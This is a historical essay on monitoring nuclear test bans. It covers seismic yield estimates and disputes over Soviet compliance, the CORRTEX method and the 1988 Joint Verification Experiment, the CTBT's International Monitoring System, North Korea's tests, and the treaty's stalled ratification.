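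American scientists had known about this since the mid-1960s. In 1965 the United States fired Longshot, an 80-kiloton device, on an Alaskan island where the rock also transmits waves well. The Nevada formula put its yield at 300 kilotons.

The constants in the government's formula were secret, but the formulas that Richards and Zavales give for the two test sites show how large the error could be. Under their Kazakhstan formula, a legal explosion of 150 kilotons has a magnitude of about 6.1, which their Nevada formula would convert to about 470 kilotons. Subtracting the full difference between the sites, about 0.4 magnitude units, from the measured magnitude brings the estimate back to 150 kilotons. Subtracting only half the difference gives about 265 kilotons.

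The US Air Force made roughly this second mistake on purpose. When the limit took effect in 1976, its monitoring centre began reporting Soviet tests well above 150 kilotons. The Carter administration protested privately, and the Soviet government rejected the charge. In 1977 the centre's scientific panel agreed unanimously that its estimates needed correcting for the difference between the sites, but recommended only about half the correction that the data indicated, because it wanted to be sure of never underestimating a Soviet test. This rule is reasonable for an intelligence agency that fears missing a violation, but it makes tests close to the limit look like violations.

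From 1981 the US government repeatedly accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations of the treaty's 150-kiloton limit. According to the Geophysical Institute's *Nuclear Test Detection*, people who believed the charge put the largest Soviet tests at 260 to 800 kilotons. The seismologists Lynn Sykes and Ines Cifuentes calculated that the seven largest between 1976 and 1982 were all close to 150 kilotons. The Office of Technology Assessment concluded in 1988 that the Soviet record was consistent with the limit. About 10 of more than 200 Soviet tests had central estimates above 150 kilotons, but so did about as many American tests when analysts applied the same methods. If a country tests repeatedly at exactly 150 kilotons, about half of the estimates will be above the limit.

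The Soviet government did little to help its own case. Soviet censors cut articles on the alleged violations out of Western journals before the journals reached libraries, including articles that showed no violations had occurred, according to *Советско-американский проект по мониторингу подземных ядерных испытаний* (Amramina and Pilipenko, 2018), a Russian history of the joint seismic work.

### What a factor of two means

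The Reagan administration said that its yield estimates were uncertain by "a factor of two". This means that if a test has a true yield of 150 kilotons, 95 per cent of estimates will fall between 75 and 300 kilotons. Most will be much closer to the true yield than to either end of that range, with more than half between 118 and 190 kilotons.

Robert Barker, who led the American team in the testing talks, told Congress in 1987 that a Soviet test measured at 150 kilotons might "with 95 percent probability" have a yield as high as 300. The 95 percent is the probability that the yield lies anywhere within the range of uncertainty, not that it is close to 300. A 300-kiloton explosion has less than one chance in 40 of producing an estimate of 150 or below, and the same chance of producing one above 600. In *Monitoring Yields of Underground Nuclear Tests Using Hydrodynamic Methods* (1988), the physicist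 Frederick Lamb pointed out that the odds of going undetected fall quickly with repeated violations. The chance that two 300-kiloton tests would both appear legal is about 1 in 1,600.

A government planning to cheat cannot know in advance whether random error will help it. A 200-kiloton test could look like 150 kilotons or 250. This argument does not apply to systematic error, which shifts every estimate from a site in the same direction. But the known systematic error made Soviet tests look too large, so it would not have helped the Soviet Union cheat.

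In June 1988 William Burns, the director of the arms control agency, told a House committee that the United States could not yet verify Soviet compliance beyond reasonable doubt, and added: "That is why we say that it is likely the Soviets are violating". He presented uncertainty about yields as evidence of a violation, when it was a reason to withhold judgement.

Seismologists already had a way to reduce the random part of the uncertainty. Besides the P wave, they could measure surface waves and the Lg wave, which travels through the crust and can cross a continent. If the errors in these measurements are independent, they partly cancel out when analysts combine them. For methods that each have an uncertainty factor K, combining Z of them gives

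F = K^(1/√Z)

where F is the new factor. With K equal to two, the results are:

| Independent methods combined | Uncertainty factor | Range containing 95% of estimates of a 150-kt test |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 75–300 kt |
| 2 | 1.6 | about 94–240 kt |
| 3 | 1.5 | 100–225 kt |

Officials kept quoting a factor of two because the government had not formally adopted the combined method. Combining measurements cannot correct for differences between test sites. To do that, seismologists need to calibrate each site by recording a few explosions there whose yields they know from another source. The Office of Technology Assessment estimated that calibration could reduce the factor to 1.3, the level seismologists achieved in Nevada.

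The 1974 treaty already required each side, after ratification, to give the other the yields of two tests from each geologically distinct part of its test site, for use in calibration. The United States refused to ratify until it could measure yields better, which delayed its receipt of data that would have improved its measurements. The administration could reply that the treaty gave it no independent way to check the yields the Soviets reported, and many experts shared that concern. But officials could have compared the reported yields with their own records, and it is hard to see why they would have preferred to have no figures at all.

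The Nixon and Ford administrations had considered a factor of two good enough. They reasoned that the monitors would notice a sustained programme of oversized tests and that a single undetected one would gain Moscow little. Reagan's officials answered that an illegal test of 300 or 450 kilotons had become more useful to Soviet designers, because Soviet missiles now carried smaller warheads of around 500 kilotons. Van der Vink and Paine thought that large tests had become less important, because missiles were more accurate and designers could predict high yields from smaller tests. Seismologists could not settle this disagreement, since it was about how much a violation would matter.

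### American seismometers in Kazakhstan

Mikhail Gorbachev stopped Soviet testing in August 1985 and offered to make the halt permanent if the United States joined it. Reagan refused, partly on the grounds that nobody could verify a ban. On 28 May 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC) signed an agreement with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to put three seismic stations around each country's main test site. According to NRDC's *Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project Status Report* (1986), the project was meant to show that verification was no obstacle to a ban.

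Thomas Cochran, a physicist at NRDC, had conceived the project. Seismologists from the Scripps Institution in San Diego ran the equipment, and Yevgeny Velikhov, a vice-president of the Academy, signed for the Soviet side. NRDC expected to spend $2.4 million in the first year. The Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1986) reported that the Americans installed their first instruments in July, less than two months after the signing.

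The stations were at Karkaralinsk, Bayanaul and Karasu, 200 to 300 kilometres from the test site. In 1987 the teams replaced the portable instruments with sensitive seismometers in boreholes about 100 metres deep. They calibrated the network with chemical explosions of 10 and 20 tons. Two minutes before one scheduled explosion, the recording pen began to move, and many of those present thought the charge had gone off early. Holly Eissler, an American seismologist, immediately recognised the trace as a distant earthquake. The explosion took place on time, and its waves arrived about 25 seconds later.

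Amramina and Pilipenko report that seismologists could use the stations to locate explosions to within three to five kilometres. The data also confirmed that the rock in Kazakhstan weakens seismic waves less than the rock in Nevada, so at equal distances a Soviet explosion should produce a signal more than twice as large as an American explosion of the same yield.

For the other half of the exchange, the American government would let Soviet seismologists visit the proposed sites in Nevada only if they also watched a nuclear test and a demonstration of the yield-measuring system that the administration favoured. They declined, so they had to choose their sites from information their American colleagues supplied. The Nevada network began operating in early 1988.

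Participants told Amramina and Pilipenko that specialists already knew most of the findings. They thought the project was valuable because it showed politicians and the public what seismologists could do. Its clearest political effect was in the US House of Representatives, which voted on 8 August 1986 to cut off funding for all but the smallest nuclear tests for a year. NRDC says its project influenced moderates such as Les Aspin, who took it as a sign that the Soviet attitude to verification had changed. NRDC has an interest in claiming this success, but the timing is consistent with its account. The provision did not become law because the House dropped it in negotiations with the Senate that autumn.

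The administration did not change its position. In 1987 members of Congress proposed that the US Geological Survey install 12 stations in the Soviet Union, which Moscow seemed ready to accept. The White House rejected the plan, while Barker complained to the Senate that seismologists had no hard data on Soviet explosions. In June 1988 the administration again complained about the lack of data, but told a House committee that in-country stations would serve "no practical purpose" for comparison with its own system. Its rejection of the stations suggests that getting accurate yields was not its only concern.

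### Measuring yield with a crushed cable

The administration wanted a system called CORRTEX, short for Continuous Reflectometry for Radius versus Time Experiments. Engineers lower an electrical cable into a hole drilled parallel to the one that holds the bomb, about ten metres away for a test near 150 kilotons. The shock wave crushes the cable from the bottom up as it spreads through the rock. Equipment on the surface sends a pulse down the cable every 10 to 90 millionths of a second. Each pulse bounces back from the point where the cable is crushed, so its travel time shows how much cable is left.

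Analysts convert the length of cable into the radius of the shock wave with Pythagoras's theorem, using the distance between the two holes. They then fit the measurements to an empirical formula:

R = 6.29 W^(1/3) (t / W^(1/3))^0.475

where R is the radius in metres, t the time since the explosion in thousandths of a second and W the yield in kilotons. In this formula the yield grows as nearly the sixth power of the radius, so small errors in distance matter a great deal. The shock wave from a 150-kiloton explosion reaches about 19 metres after 1.6 thousandths of a second. An error of one metre is only 5 per cent of that radius, but it changes the estimated yield by about 50 kilotons. Engineers must therefore survey both holes very precisely.

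The formula works because, for a short interval, the radius of the shock wave is almost the same in all the rock types in which the United States had tested. Lamb noted that physicists did not fully understand why, and that some other rocks behave quite differently. Analysts also have to know which part of the record to use. For Piledriver, a 62-kiloton American test in granite, a wide selection of data gave yield estimates from 45 to 175 kilotons, averaging 110. A narrower selection, based on experience with earlier tests, gave an average of 60.

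The State Department expected CORRTEX to be accurate to a factor of 1.3 for Soviet tests above 50 kilotons. Both CORRTEX and seismology infer the yield from the movement of the surrounding rock, although officials called only CORRTEX a "direct" measurement. A study by the Office of Technology Assessment found that CORRTEX would not be significantly more accurate than well-calibrated seismic methods. Administration witnesses told a House committee that the study was "flawed". The committee asked them for technical evidence, but they produced none, and its chairman criticised their unsupported charges in a foreword to the published hearing.

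CORRTEX also required much more access. Foreign personnel would spend about ten weeks at the test site before each explosion and examine the outside of the canister holding the bomb. Their cables could pick up the explosion's electromagnetic pulse, which contains information about the weapon's design, so American engineers built the recorders not to capture it. The method was unreliable below several tens of kilotons, because for smaller explosions the cable would have to be within a few metres of the bomb. It could not detect secret tests, because inspectors had to know where the bomb was before it exploded.

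Lamb suggested using CORRTEX on one or two explosions to calibrate the Soviet site and relying on seismology afterwards. This would have given similar accuracy with far less intrusion. The administration wanted to use CORRTEX routinely, and did not explain why the treaty needed accuracy to within a factor of 1.3.

### Two explosions in 1988

In April 1987 the Soviet Union proposed that it and the United States compare methods at each other's test sites. On 17 September they agreed to open full negotiations, starting with better verification of the 1974 and 1976 treaties so that the United States could ratify them. Talks on lower limits would follow, with an end to all testing as the ultimate aim. Reagan and Gorbachev approved the Joint Verification Experiment at their Washington summit in December.

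Twenty specialists from each side visited the other's site in January 1988, and the two governments signed a 105-page agreement on procedures in May. Soviet engineers said they could not drill two holes to the required depth and close enough together, so the United States flew in its own drilling rig and crew. Moving the equipment and staff took seven of the largest American transport aircraft. In June the two sides also exchanged the yields of five past tests each, which gave American seismologists some of the calibration data they had lacked since 1974.

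The Soviets had suggested that each country bring its own bomb to the other's site. The visitors would then have known the yield from the bomb's design and could have judged both methods against it. Instead, each country used its own bomb at its own site. The two sides agreed to treat the reading from a cable in the bomb's own hole as the true yield, so they would judge CORRTEX largely by comparing it with another measurement of the same kind.

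The first explosion, Kearsarge, took place in Nevada on 17 August. A US official told the Los Angeles Times (*Nevada A-Blast Set*) that the $25 million test's only purpose was to demonstrate the monitoring equipment. Its planned yield was about 140 kilotons. According to press reports, the two CORRTEX readings were about 155 and 163 kilotons, which would have put the American test over the treaty's limit. The Soviet news agency TASS reported that Soviet seismic stations had measured 140 kilotons, which cleared the United States of a violation. American seismic data reportedly also gave about 140 kilotons.

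The State Department said that CORRTEX was accurate to within 15 per cent in Nevada. Lamb calculated that, if this was right and the yield was 140 kilotons, the chance of two readings so high was only about one in 300. But both readings were within the factor of 1.3 that the department expected at Soviet sites. Viktor Mikhailov, who led the Soviet technical team in Nevada, later put the yield at 180 kilotons, which is difficult to reconcile with the reported seismic results. On balance, CORRTEX worked but showed no clear advantage over seismology, even at the site its developers knew best.

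The second explosion, at Semipalatinsk on 14 September, had an estimated yield of 113 kilotons based on seismic data. The United States used CORRTEX there but chose not to set up seismic stations near the site, so it missed a chance to compare the two methods at close range. The same day, the White House said that the experiments had shown CORRTEX to be effective and unintrusive, and that the Soviet Union should now be able to accept its routine use (Reagan Library, 1988).

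The American government kept the Soviet yields secret, although Cochran testified under oath that a Soviet deputy foreign minister said his delegation had proposed publishing them. In 1989 a Soviet journal published the yields of many earlier tests. An array in Norway had recorded Lg waves from four of the more recent tests, and the yields estimated from those waves were all within 30 per cent of the published figures. Four explosions are a small sample, but the array matched the accuracy expected of CORRTEX at ten metres while recording weak signals from thousands of kilometres away.

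### Was verification a pretext?

Van der Vink and Paine argue that the administration used the dispute over accuracy to avoid a complete ban. They say officials exaggerated the uncertainty of seismology, refused opportunities to reduce it, and then promoted CORRTEX, which was useless for monitoring a complete ban. Work on CORRTEX would also leave the two governments less time to spend on ending tests. The agencies that decided whether a treaty was verifiable also opposed further limits.

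Their best evidence comes from Frank Gaffney, who had just left a senior post in the Defense Department. In 1988 he wrote that officials who hoped to slow progress towards a test ban regarded the "inherent limitations of CORRTEX" as virtues. White House officials told *Scientific American* much the same in private. Gaffney opposed a ban himself, so he had no reason to invent a story that embarrassed other opponents of one.

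Part of van der Vink and Paine's argument is weaker. They also cite a 1979 American offer to put a seismic station at Obninsk, near Moscow, which the United States withdrew after the Soviets had accepted it. But President Carter wanted a complete ban, and he withdrew the offer because of controls on technology exports after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. Both writers also had a stake in the dispute, since Paine worked for NRDC and van der Vink for IRIS, a consortium of universities that was installing seismic stations in the Soviet Union.

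The administration was open about its opposition to a complete ban. In a statement on the day of the Nevada explosion (Reagan Library, 1988), the White House said that the United States must keep testing for as long as it relied on nuclear weapons, to ensure they were reliable, safe and effective. It called CORRTEX the most accurate technique available and described the administration's approach to testing as practical and measured. Someone who accepts that weapons need testing can reasonably prefer a well-monitored limit to a ban.

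The charge that officials used verification as a pretext is therefore more convincing for the 150-kiloton limit than for a complete ban. Officials said they could not ratify the 1974 treaty because seismology was too inaccurate, yet they turned down the stations that would have made it more accurate. They openly gave their main reason for opposing a complete ban, and no improvement in seismology would have addressed it.

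### What the experiment changed

The demonstration was aimed mainly at the Soviet Union, whose tests the United States wanted to monitor. The White House already trusted CORRTEX, and said that it hoped to give the Soviet Union "the information it needs to accept" routine use of CORRTEX. Moscow needed to know whether it could let American specialists work beside a Soviet bomb for weeks without revealing the bomb's design or disrupting the test programme, and the experiment was a good way to find out. Each side learned what the other would need to see, and the negotiators in Geneva could base rules on procedures that their own engineers had tried.

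The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment* credits these steps with making ratification possible. Mikhailov thought the main result was personal contact with American weapons scientists, not the monitoring procedures. Evgeny Avrorin, a Soviet weapons scientist who also took part, said the two sides built trust by working through the job step by step. Both men were recalling a high point of their careers, but their accounts agree with what the two governments did next. In February 1990 the US government stopped calling Soviet violations "likely" and said only that "past evidence suggested" some tests had exceeded the limit. New protocols in June allowed on-site measurement of large tests and gave the monitoring side data from three seismic stations in the testing country, so each government got the method it had asked for.

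Gorbachev had made the larger political decisions before the experiment. He had stopped testing for 19 months, admitted American seismologists and agreed that the old treaties should be ratified before talks on a complete ban. The experiment was part of that agreement. A Soviet foreign ministry official told Paine in 1990 that, after the moratorium failed to change American policy, Soviet negotiators had tried above all "not to offend" the Reagan and Bush administrations, because they wanted agreements on strategic weapons and on conventional forces in Europe. If he was right, Moscow might have accepted CORRTEX even after a less successful experiment. Brezhnev's government seems less likely to have admitted American drilling crews to Semipalatinsk, however good their equipment was.

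The experiment probably brought ratification forward by turning the Soviet Union's willingness to accept inspectors into workable rules. It had little effect on the size of nuclear tests, because both countries had been observing the limit since 1976. In *Verifying a Nuclear Test Ban*, a talk from October 1988, Cochran expected the experiment to lead to ratification and then to negotiations on a lower limit or a quota of tests. He was right about ratification, but when President Bush sent the treaties to the Senate in 1990, he said the new arrangements would have to operate for an unspecified period before he would consider further limits. The Soviet Union carried out its last nuclear test on 24 October 1990, seven weeks before the treaty entered into force, so American inspectors never used CORRTEX on a Soviet explosion under the new rules.

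## The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty and its monitoring network

On 10 September 1996, the United Nations General Assembly voted 158 to 3 to adopt the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT), which forbids nuclear explosions of any size. By then, seismologists had spent twenty years designing and rehearsing a way to monitor such a ban. Their network now runs continuously and has recorded all six of North Korea's tests, but the treaty has never come into force.

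### Three trials

After a meeting of experts in Geneva in July 1973, two Swedish researchers, Ola Dahlman and Hans Israelsson, concluded that occasional meetings would not make progress and that governments needed a standing group of scientists. The Geneva disarmament conference created one, the Group of Scientific Experts, on 22 July 1976. *The GSE Story* (Console, 2025), a history by an Italian member, describes the group's task as specifying a global network of stations, the links that would carry their data and the centres that would analyse it. Both American and Soviet seismologists took part.

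A station could send a few measurements of each signal, such as its arrival time and amplitude, or the recording itself. The group began in 1978 with measurements, which were small enough to send by telex. But a foreign analyst who receives only measurements has to trust the person who made them.

| Trial | Countries | Stations | What they sent | Data centres |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October–December 1984 | 37 | 75 | Measurements | 3 |
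| April–June 1991 | 34 | 60 | Measurements and recordings | 4 |
| January 1995–February 2000 | 60 by the end | 133 by the end | Continuous recordings from the main stations | 1 |

The 1984 trial showed that countries could pool their readings over the links weather services used, but that their equipment and procedures varied too much.

In 1991 centres in Moscow, Stockholm, Canberra and the Washington area analysed the same data and then tried to reconcile their results. All four had reported only about 40 per cent of the events in the final bulletins, according to a progress report to the Conference on Disarmament (1991). More than half of the 65,000 signals could not be matched to any event. About half the stations were in or near Europe, so the network recorded many small European quarry blasts but covered Africa and South America thinly. The organisers concluded that a real system should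 have a single data centre.

According to the same progress report, the group had not yet studied identification, although the subject was crucial for governments. After 15 years and two trials, the group had shown that rival states could share seismic data, but it had not tried to show that the data would reveal cheating.

The United States hosted the single centre for the next trial in Arlington, Virginia, at an estimated cost of $30 million a year. After the first year Frode Ringdal (1996), the group's scientific secretary, reported in *Monitoring a CTBT* that one centre could handle the load, and that the network performed as theory predicted wherever it had enough stations. He was assessing his own project, but he openly acknowledged that coverage was still uneven and that much work remained before the network could locate events to within 1,000 square kilometres. The trial ended on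 20 February 2000, when, as North and Stead describe, a permanent centre in Vienna took over. By then the Arlington bulletins had listed 99,212 events, about 53 a day.

### What the trials contributed to the treaty

The trials cannot explain why governments decided to negotiate. The 1984 trial succeeded but led to no talks. The Conference on Disarmament agreed to negotiate in August 1993, more than a year before the Arlington centre began regular operation. By then the main nuclear powers had changed their policies for other reasons. The Soviet Union had stopped testing in 1990. In 1992 the US Congress imposed a nine-month moratorium and told the president to report on a plan for achieving a complete ban by September 1996, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty* (2008). *NORSAR and the Nuclear Test Ban* credits the end of the Cold War and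 these moratoria with making negotiations possible, even though Ringdal, Mykkeltveit and Kværna, the Norwegian seismologists who wrote it, had worked on the trials and had reason to credit seismology.

Politics also limited the trials. In August 1986, the year after Gorbachev came to power, the Soviet Union proposed exchanging recordings as well as measurements. The more convincing trial of 1991 was possible partly because the Soviet government had already become more open.

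The nuclear powers also needed a substitute for testing. In 1993 Congress and President Clinton set up the Stockpile Stewardship Program, which uses computer simulation, laboratory experiments and inspections to judge whether ageing warheads still work. When Clinton decided in 1995 to seek a complete ban, he made this programme the first of six conditions. The sixth was that the president would be prepared to withdraw from the treaty if an essential type of weapon could no longer be certified without a test. France fired a final series of tests in 1995 and 1996, partly to gather data for its own simulations, and China tested until July 1996. Each of the five recognised nuclear powers had therefore decided before signing that it could do without further tests.

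The trials' influence is much clearer in the treaty's contents. In March 1994 members of the group presented their plan for the Arlington system, and the negotiators saw that they could save money by taking over its data centre. The negotiators drew most of the treaty's 50 main seismic stations from the trial, and chose 120 supporting stations by slightly altering the group's list.

But the treaty also includes networks that detect sound in the air, sound in the sea and radioactive debris. Few countries had shared any experience of these methods, and nobody had tried them in an international test comparable in size to the seismic trials. The negotiators included them anyway, after their experts explained to one another what the methods could do. They left out satellites mainly because of the cost. The seismic trials made the treaty faster and cheaper to write, but governments accepted the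 other methods without a similar demonstration.

### The International Monitoring System

The treaty specifies 337 facilities:

| Type | Number | What it senses |
|---|---|---|
| Primary seismic stations | 50 | Ground movement, reported continuously |
| Auxiliary seismic stations | 120 | Ground movement, reported on request |
| Infrasound stations | 60 | Pressure waves in the air, too low in pitch for people to hear |
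| Hydroacoustic stations | 11 | Sound waves in the oceans |
| Radionuclide stations | 80 | Radioactive particles and, at some stations, radioactive gas |
| Radionuclide laboratories | 16 | Samples that need further analysis |

Eleven stations are enough to cover the oceans because sound travels far in water. Six use underwater microphones, and the other five use seismometers on islands with steep shores, where an arriving sound wave turns into a seismic wave. At the radionuclide stations, pumps draw air through filters that catch particles. The gas detectors measure xenon, which escapes from underground more easily than other products of an explosion because it does not react with rock.

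The treaty's organisation in Vienna, the CTBTO, counted 307 certified facilities in operation in February 2026 (CTBTO, 2026). It budgeted about $2.9 billion between 1997 and 2023 (CTBTO, 2023).

### From a signal to a bulletin

Many of the primary stations are arrays, groups of seismometers spread over several kilometres or more. A wave from a given direction reaches each instrument at a slightly different moment. A computer shifts the recordings to cancel those delays and adds them together, so that the signal grows while the random noise partly cancels out. If the noise at each instrument is independent, n instruments improve the signal-to-noise ratio by a factor of √n. An array of 25 can therefore detect a signal one fifth the size of the smallest that a single instrument could detect, a gain of 0.7 magnitude units.

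The next step is to decide which signals belong to the same event. Older programs guessed a location and searched through combinations of signals that might fit it. In 1989 Ringdal and Kværna developed a different method, which American contractors later extended to the whole world using a grid of 2,562 points, on average about 450 kilometres apart. For each point and each moment, the computer works out when waves from an event there would have reached every station, and counts the stations that recorded a signal at the right time. If enough did, it declares an event and refines the location.

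Analysts then correct the automatic list, add data from the auxiliary stations and publish a reviewed bulletin. A second, screened bulletin omits events that are clearly natural, for example because they are too deep. Neither bulletin includes a judgement about whether a country violated the treaty. The treaty leaves that to the member states, and those without their own seismologists may struggle to decide.

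An incident from 1979 shows why the later steps matter. On 16 September, Soviet engineers set off a nuclear device of a third of a kiloton beside a Ukrainian coal mine to see whether the blast would clear methane. Norway's largest seismic array, 2,200 kilometres away, detected it automatically at magnitude 3.3. The analyst thought the signal too poor to include in the bulletin, and the staff erased the digital recording after a year, as was usual. Ringdal and colleagues found the entry for the detection in their archive only after a Russian newspaper revealed the explosion in 1992. They think today's network would locate such an event and flag it as suspicious.

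They also devised a way for a computer to calculate the largest explosion that could have gone unnoticed at a particular site, rather than list the events that stations detected. At Novaya Zemlya, the Russian test site in the Arctic, this could improve monitoring about tenfold over standard processing. Analysts can also use it to identify which hours to examine, such as those when waves from a large earthquake might have hidden a test.

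### North Korea's first test

North Korea carried out its first nuclear test on 9 October 2006, when the network was little more than half built. Twenty-two of the network's seismic stations recorded the explosion, and member states received an automatic estimate of the time, place and magnitude within about two hours. The magnitude was about 4.1. Using the formulas for the two main Cold War test sites, the yield would be 0.3 kilotons in rock like Kazakhstan's and 1.7 kilotons in rock like Nevada's. Most published estimates were below 1 kiloton.

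Seismologists identified the event as an explosion because its compression waves were strong relative to its shear waves. The older method of comparing surface waves with body waves was less conclusive for such a small event. But a large enough conventional explosion would have produced the same seismic signals.

The proof that the explosion was nuclear came from radioactive debris that American aircraft collected on 11 October. The US government announced the finding five days later. The network's own evidence came about twelve days after the test, when its station at Yellowknife in northern Canada, some 7,000 kilometres away, began to record unusual amounts of xenon-133. This gas has a half-life of about five days, so only about a fifth of it was left by then. Analysts ran weather models backwards and found that the air could have come from the test site. They also had to rule out as the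 source a Canadian laboratory that released the same gas while making medical isotopes.

This evidence depends on a leak. North Korea's next test, in 2009, was larger, but the network found no xenon from it.

India announced two small explosions on 13 May 1998, with a combined yield of less than a kiloton, and seismologists abroad found no signal from either. Ringdal and colleagues therefore overstate the network's record when they write that it detected every Indian, Pakistani and North Korean test since 1998.

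### How small a test can the network find?

In its February 2026 statement, the CTBTO said that the system could identify explosions of about 500 tons of TNT or more. The designers had aimed for 1,000 tons. Stations routinely detect much smaller events that analysts cannot identify, although news reports sometimes give 500 tons as the smallest explosion the network can detect.

In 2002 the US National Academies concluded that the finished network would detect explosions in hard rock down to about 100 tons across Europe, Asia, North America and North Africa, and that no state could be confident of hiding a test larger than 1 or 2 kilotons, whatever method it used. These figures are not directly comparable with the 500 tons, because the first applies to favourable regions and the second concerns a cheat's chances of success. The Academies' 2012 report found that seismic monitoring had improved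 substantially since 2002.

Monitoring is most sensitive around old test sites, because a computer can search new data for the wave pattern that a past explosion there produced. *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (Liang, 2026) cites a 2020 report from the Livermore weapons laboratory, which found that this method might reveal explosions of a few tons or less.

Decoupling, which means setting off the explosion in a large underground cavity, makes a test harder to detect. The 2012 assessment put the reduction in signal at only 20 to 40 times for a cavity in hard rock, compared with the 70 times recorded in Mississippi salt. Multiplying 500 tons by 20 gives 10 kilotons, but the Academies' estimate of what a country could hide was much lower because the tester would also have to dig the cavity unnoticed, keep the gas in, and rely on a reduction that nobody has measured at that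 size, and because seismic stations outside the official network might be close enough to record the explosion.

### Inspection on the ground

If a bulletin contains a suspicious event, a member state may request an on-site inspection. The treaty's 51-member Executive Council must decide within 96 hours, and approval requires at least 30 votes in favour. No country has the veto that the Soviet Union wanted in 1958, but 22 members can block an inspection by opposing it or abstaining.

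The inspectors would arrive within six days of the request. They could search up to 1,000 square kilometres, with no two points more than 50 kilometres apart. They would look for disturbed ground, measure radiation, sample gas from the soil and set up seismometers to record aftershocks as the rock around the explosion settled. Speed matters because the aftershocks die away and the gases decay. With further approval from the council, inspectors could drill into the suspected chamber for radioactive samples.

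The requesting state may use evidence from its own monitoring equipment as well as from the international network. Ringdal and colleagues expect governments to rely mostly on public data, such as commercial satellite images, because they won't want to reveal their secret capabilities. The researchers consider the council's vote the most critical process in the system.

The organisation has rehearsed inspections on a large scale in Kazakhstan and Jordan, but it cannot carry out a real one until the treaty is in force.

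### The Senate vote of 1999

On 13 October 1999 the US Senate rejected the treaty by 51 votes to 48; approval needed 67 votes. The vote went almost entirely along party lines, with most Republicans against.

Even perfect monitoring would not have settled the argument about the reliability of American weapons. Caspar Weinberger, a former defence secretary, said that the only assurance that the weapons would work "is to test them." Six former defence secretaries warned that after 30 years without testing, the country would depend on designers who had never seen a test. Other former officials argued that the stewardship programme was too new to judge. The Clinton administration replied that it would spend $45 billion on the programme over ten years and could leave the treaty if it lost confidence in a vital weapon.

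The evidence since 1999 favours the treaty's supporters, although sceptics had a fair point at the time that the programme for maintaining US weapons without explosive testing was unproven. By 2008 the government had completed 12 annual assessments that found the weapons safe and reliable, and in 2012 the National Academies concluded that the United States could maintain them without explosive testing if it continued to fund the work. Opponents answer that small repairs gradually turn a tested weapon into an untested one and that future threats may require new designs, and better monitoring does not address either objection.

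In August 1997 American officials suspected a Russian nuclear test after seismometers recorded a small event near Novaya Zemlya. Seismologists soon located it under the sea, well away from the test site, and most concluded that it was an earthquake. In the dispute over whether the treaty could be verified, supporters could say that the network had prevented a false accusation, and opponents could say that even experts had been unsure for weeks. The network was also far from finished in 1999, and its first station was not certified until 2000.

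The two sides also disagreed about how much certainty the treaty needed. Senator John Warner wanted proof "beyond any reasonable doubt" that the treaty was safe. Supporters argued that any test small enough to escape detection would be too small to affect the military balance.

The meaning of "zero yield" made this disagreement harder to settle. Clinton had first considered a treaty of limited duration that allowed very small explosions. In the final talks, all participating states accepted a ban with no minimum size, but the treaty does not define a nuclear explosion. The negotiators understood it to mean any explosion with a self-sustaining chain reaction, in which each splitting atom causes, on average, at least one more to split. Weapons laboratories may still use conventional explosives to compress plutonium as long as the chain reaction dies out.

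A hydronuclear experiment goes slightly past that point. It can release less nuclear energy than the conventional explosive around it, so analysts using distant seismometers cannot tell it from a permitted experiment. Critics of the treaty say that Russia and China may secretly allow themselves such experiments. Governments chose a rule that is simple to state but impossible to monitor at the lowest yields, which gave any senator who demanded certainty a reason to vote no.

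How much this matters depends on what a country could learn by cheating. According to the 2012 National Academies report, hydronuclear experiments would help mainly with safety and with checking some simple designs. Tests between 100 tons and 1 kiloton could help a country improve its warheads. The network identifies explosions in the upper half of that range, so the strongest technical argument against the treaty is that a country could hide tests of a few hundred tons, especially in cavities.

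Since 1999 the network has grown from a plan into more than 300 working facilities, but no president has brought the treaty back to the Senate for a vote. This is strong evidence that showing a method works is not enough to produce an agreement. American opponents had other reasons to vote no, and those reasons remained after the uncertainty about the instruments was gone.

### Nine missing ratifications

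Senate approval would not have been enough to bring the treaty into force, because the treaty required ratification by 44 specific countries. Early in the talks, many delegations had expected it to require only a certain number of ratifications, from any countries. The Chemical Weapons Convention had such a rule, with a threshold of 65, and by 1996 it was close to taking effect without either of the two countries that held the most chemical weapons. To avoid this, the test ban negotiators required ratification by the members of the conference that had nuclear reactors, a criterion that included every country they were worried about without singling any out.

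India objected to this rule and wanted a timetable for nuclear disarmament. When the others refused, it withdrew its four monitoring stations from the treaty, which still gives their location as "to be determined." India and Iran then blocked agreement in Geneva, where every member had a veto. Belgium resubmitted the text as its own paper, and Australia took it to the General Assembly.

By February 2026, 178 states had ratified the treaty, and CTBTO's *Tonga ratifies CTBT, completing Treaty universalisation in Pacific region* (2026) records one more since. Nine of the required 44 are missing:

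- China, Egypt, Iran, Israel and the United States have signed but not ratified.
- India, North Korea and Pakistan have not signed.
- Russia ratified in 2000 and withdrew its ratification in November 2023.

President Putin said that Russia was copying the American position and would not test unless the United States did. Russia remained a signatory and kept its monitoring stations running. Monitoring results did not prompt Russia's withdrawal of its ratification, and a better network could not have prevented it.

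Nuclear testing has nonetheless almost stopped. States carried out more than 2,000 tests before 1996, and since then only India, Pakistan and North Korea have announced any. Ringdal and colleagues credit the treaty with establishing a norm against testing. The treaty probably made it politically harder to resume testing, though the largest nuclear powers had stopped before they signed it.

### The alleged Chinese test of 2020

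On 30 October 2025 President Trump said he had ordered the Department of War to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. Lewis and Stein (2025) pointed out in *A Return to Nuclear Testing* that the department does not test nuclear weapons, so it was unclear whether he meant nuclear explosions or missile flights. Three days later the energy secretary said the tests would not involve nuclear explosions. Putin then told his officials to prepare proposals for a possible Russian test. Specialists who spoke to Losey (2025) for *Experts* expected other countries to follow if the United States resumed explosive testing, and thought testing would help those countries catch up.

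On 6 February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, an American under secretary of state, accused China of carrying out a nuclear test on 22 June 2020 and hiding it by decoupling. He also said China had prepared for tests with yields of hundreds of tons. China called the charge groundless and said the United States wanted a pretext to resume its own tests.

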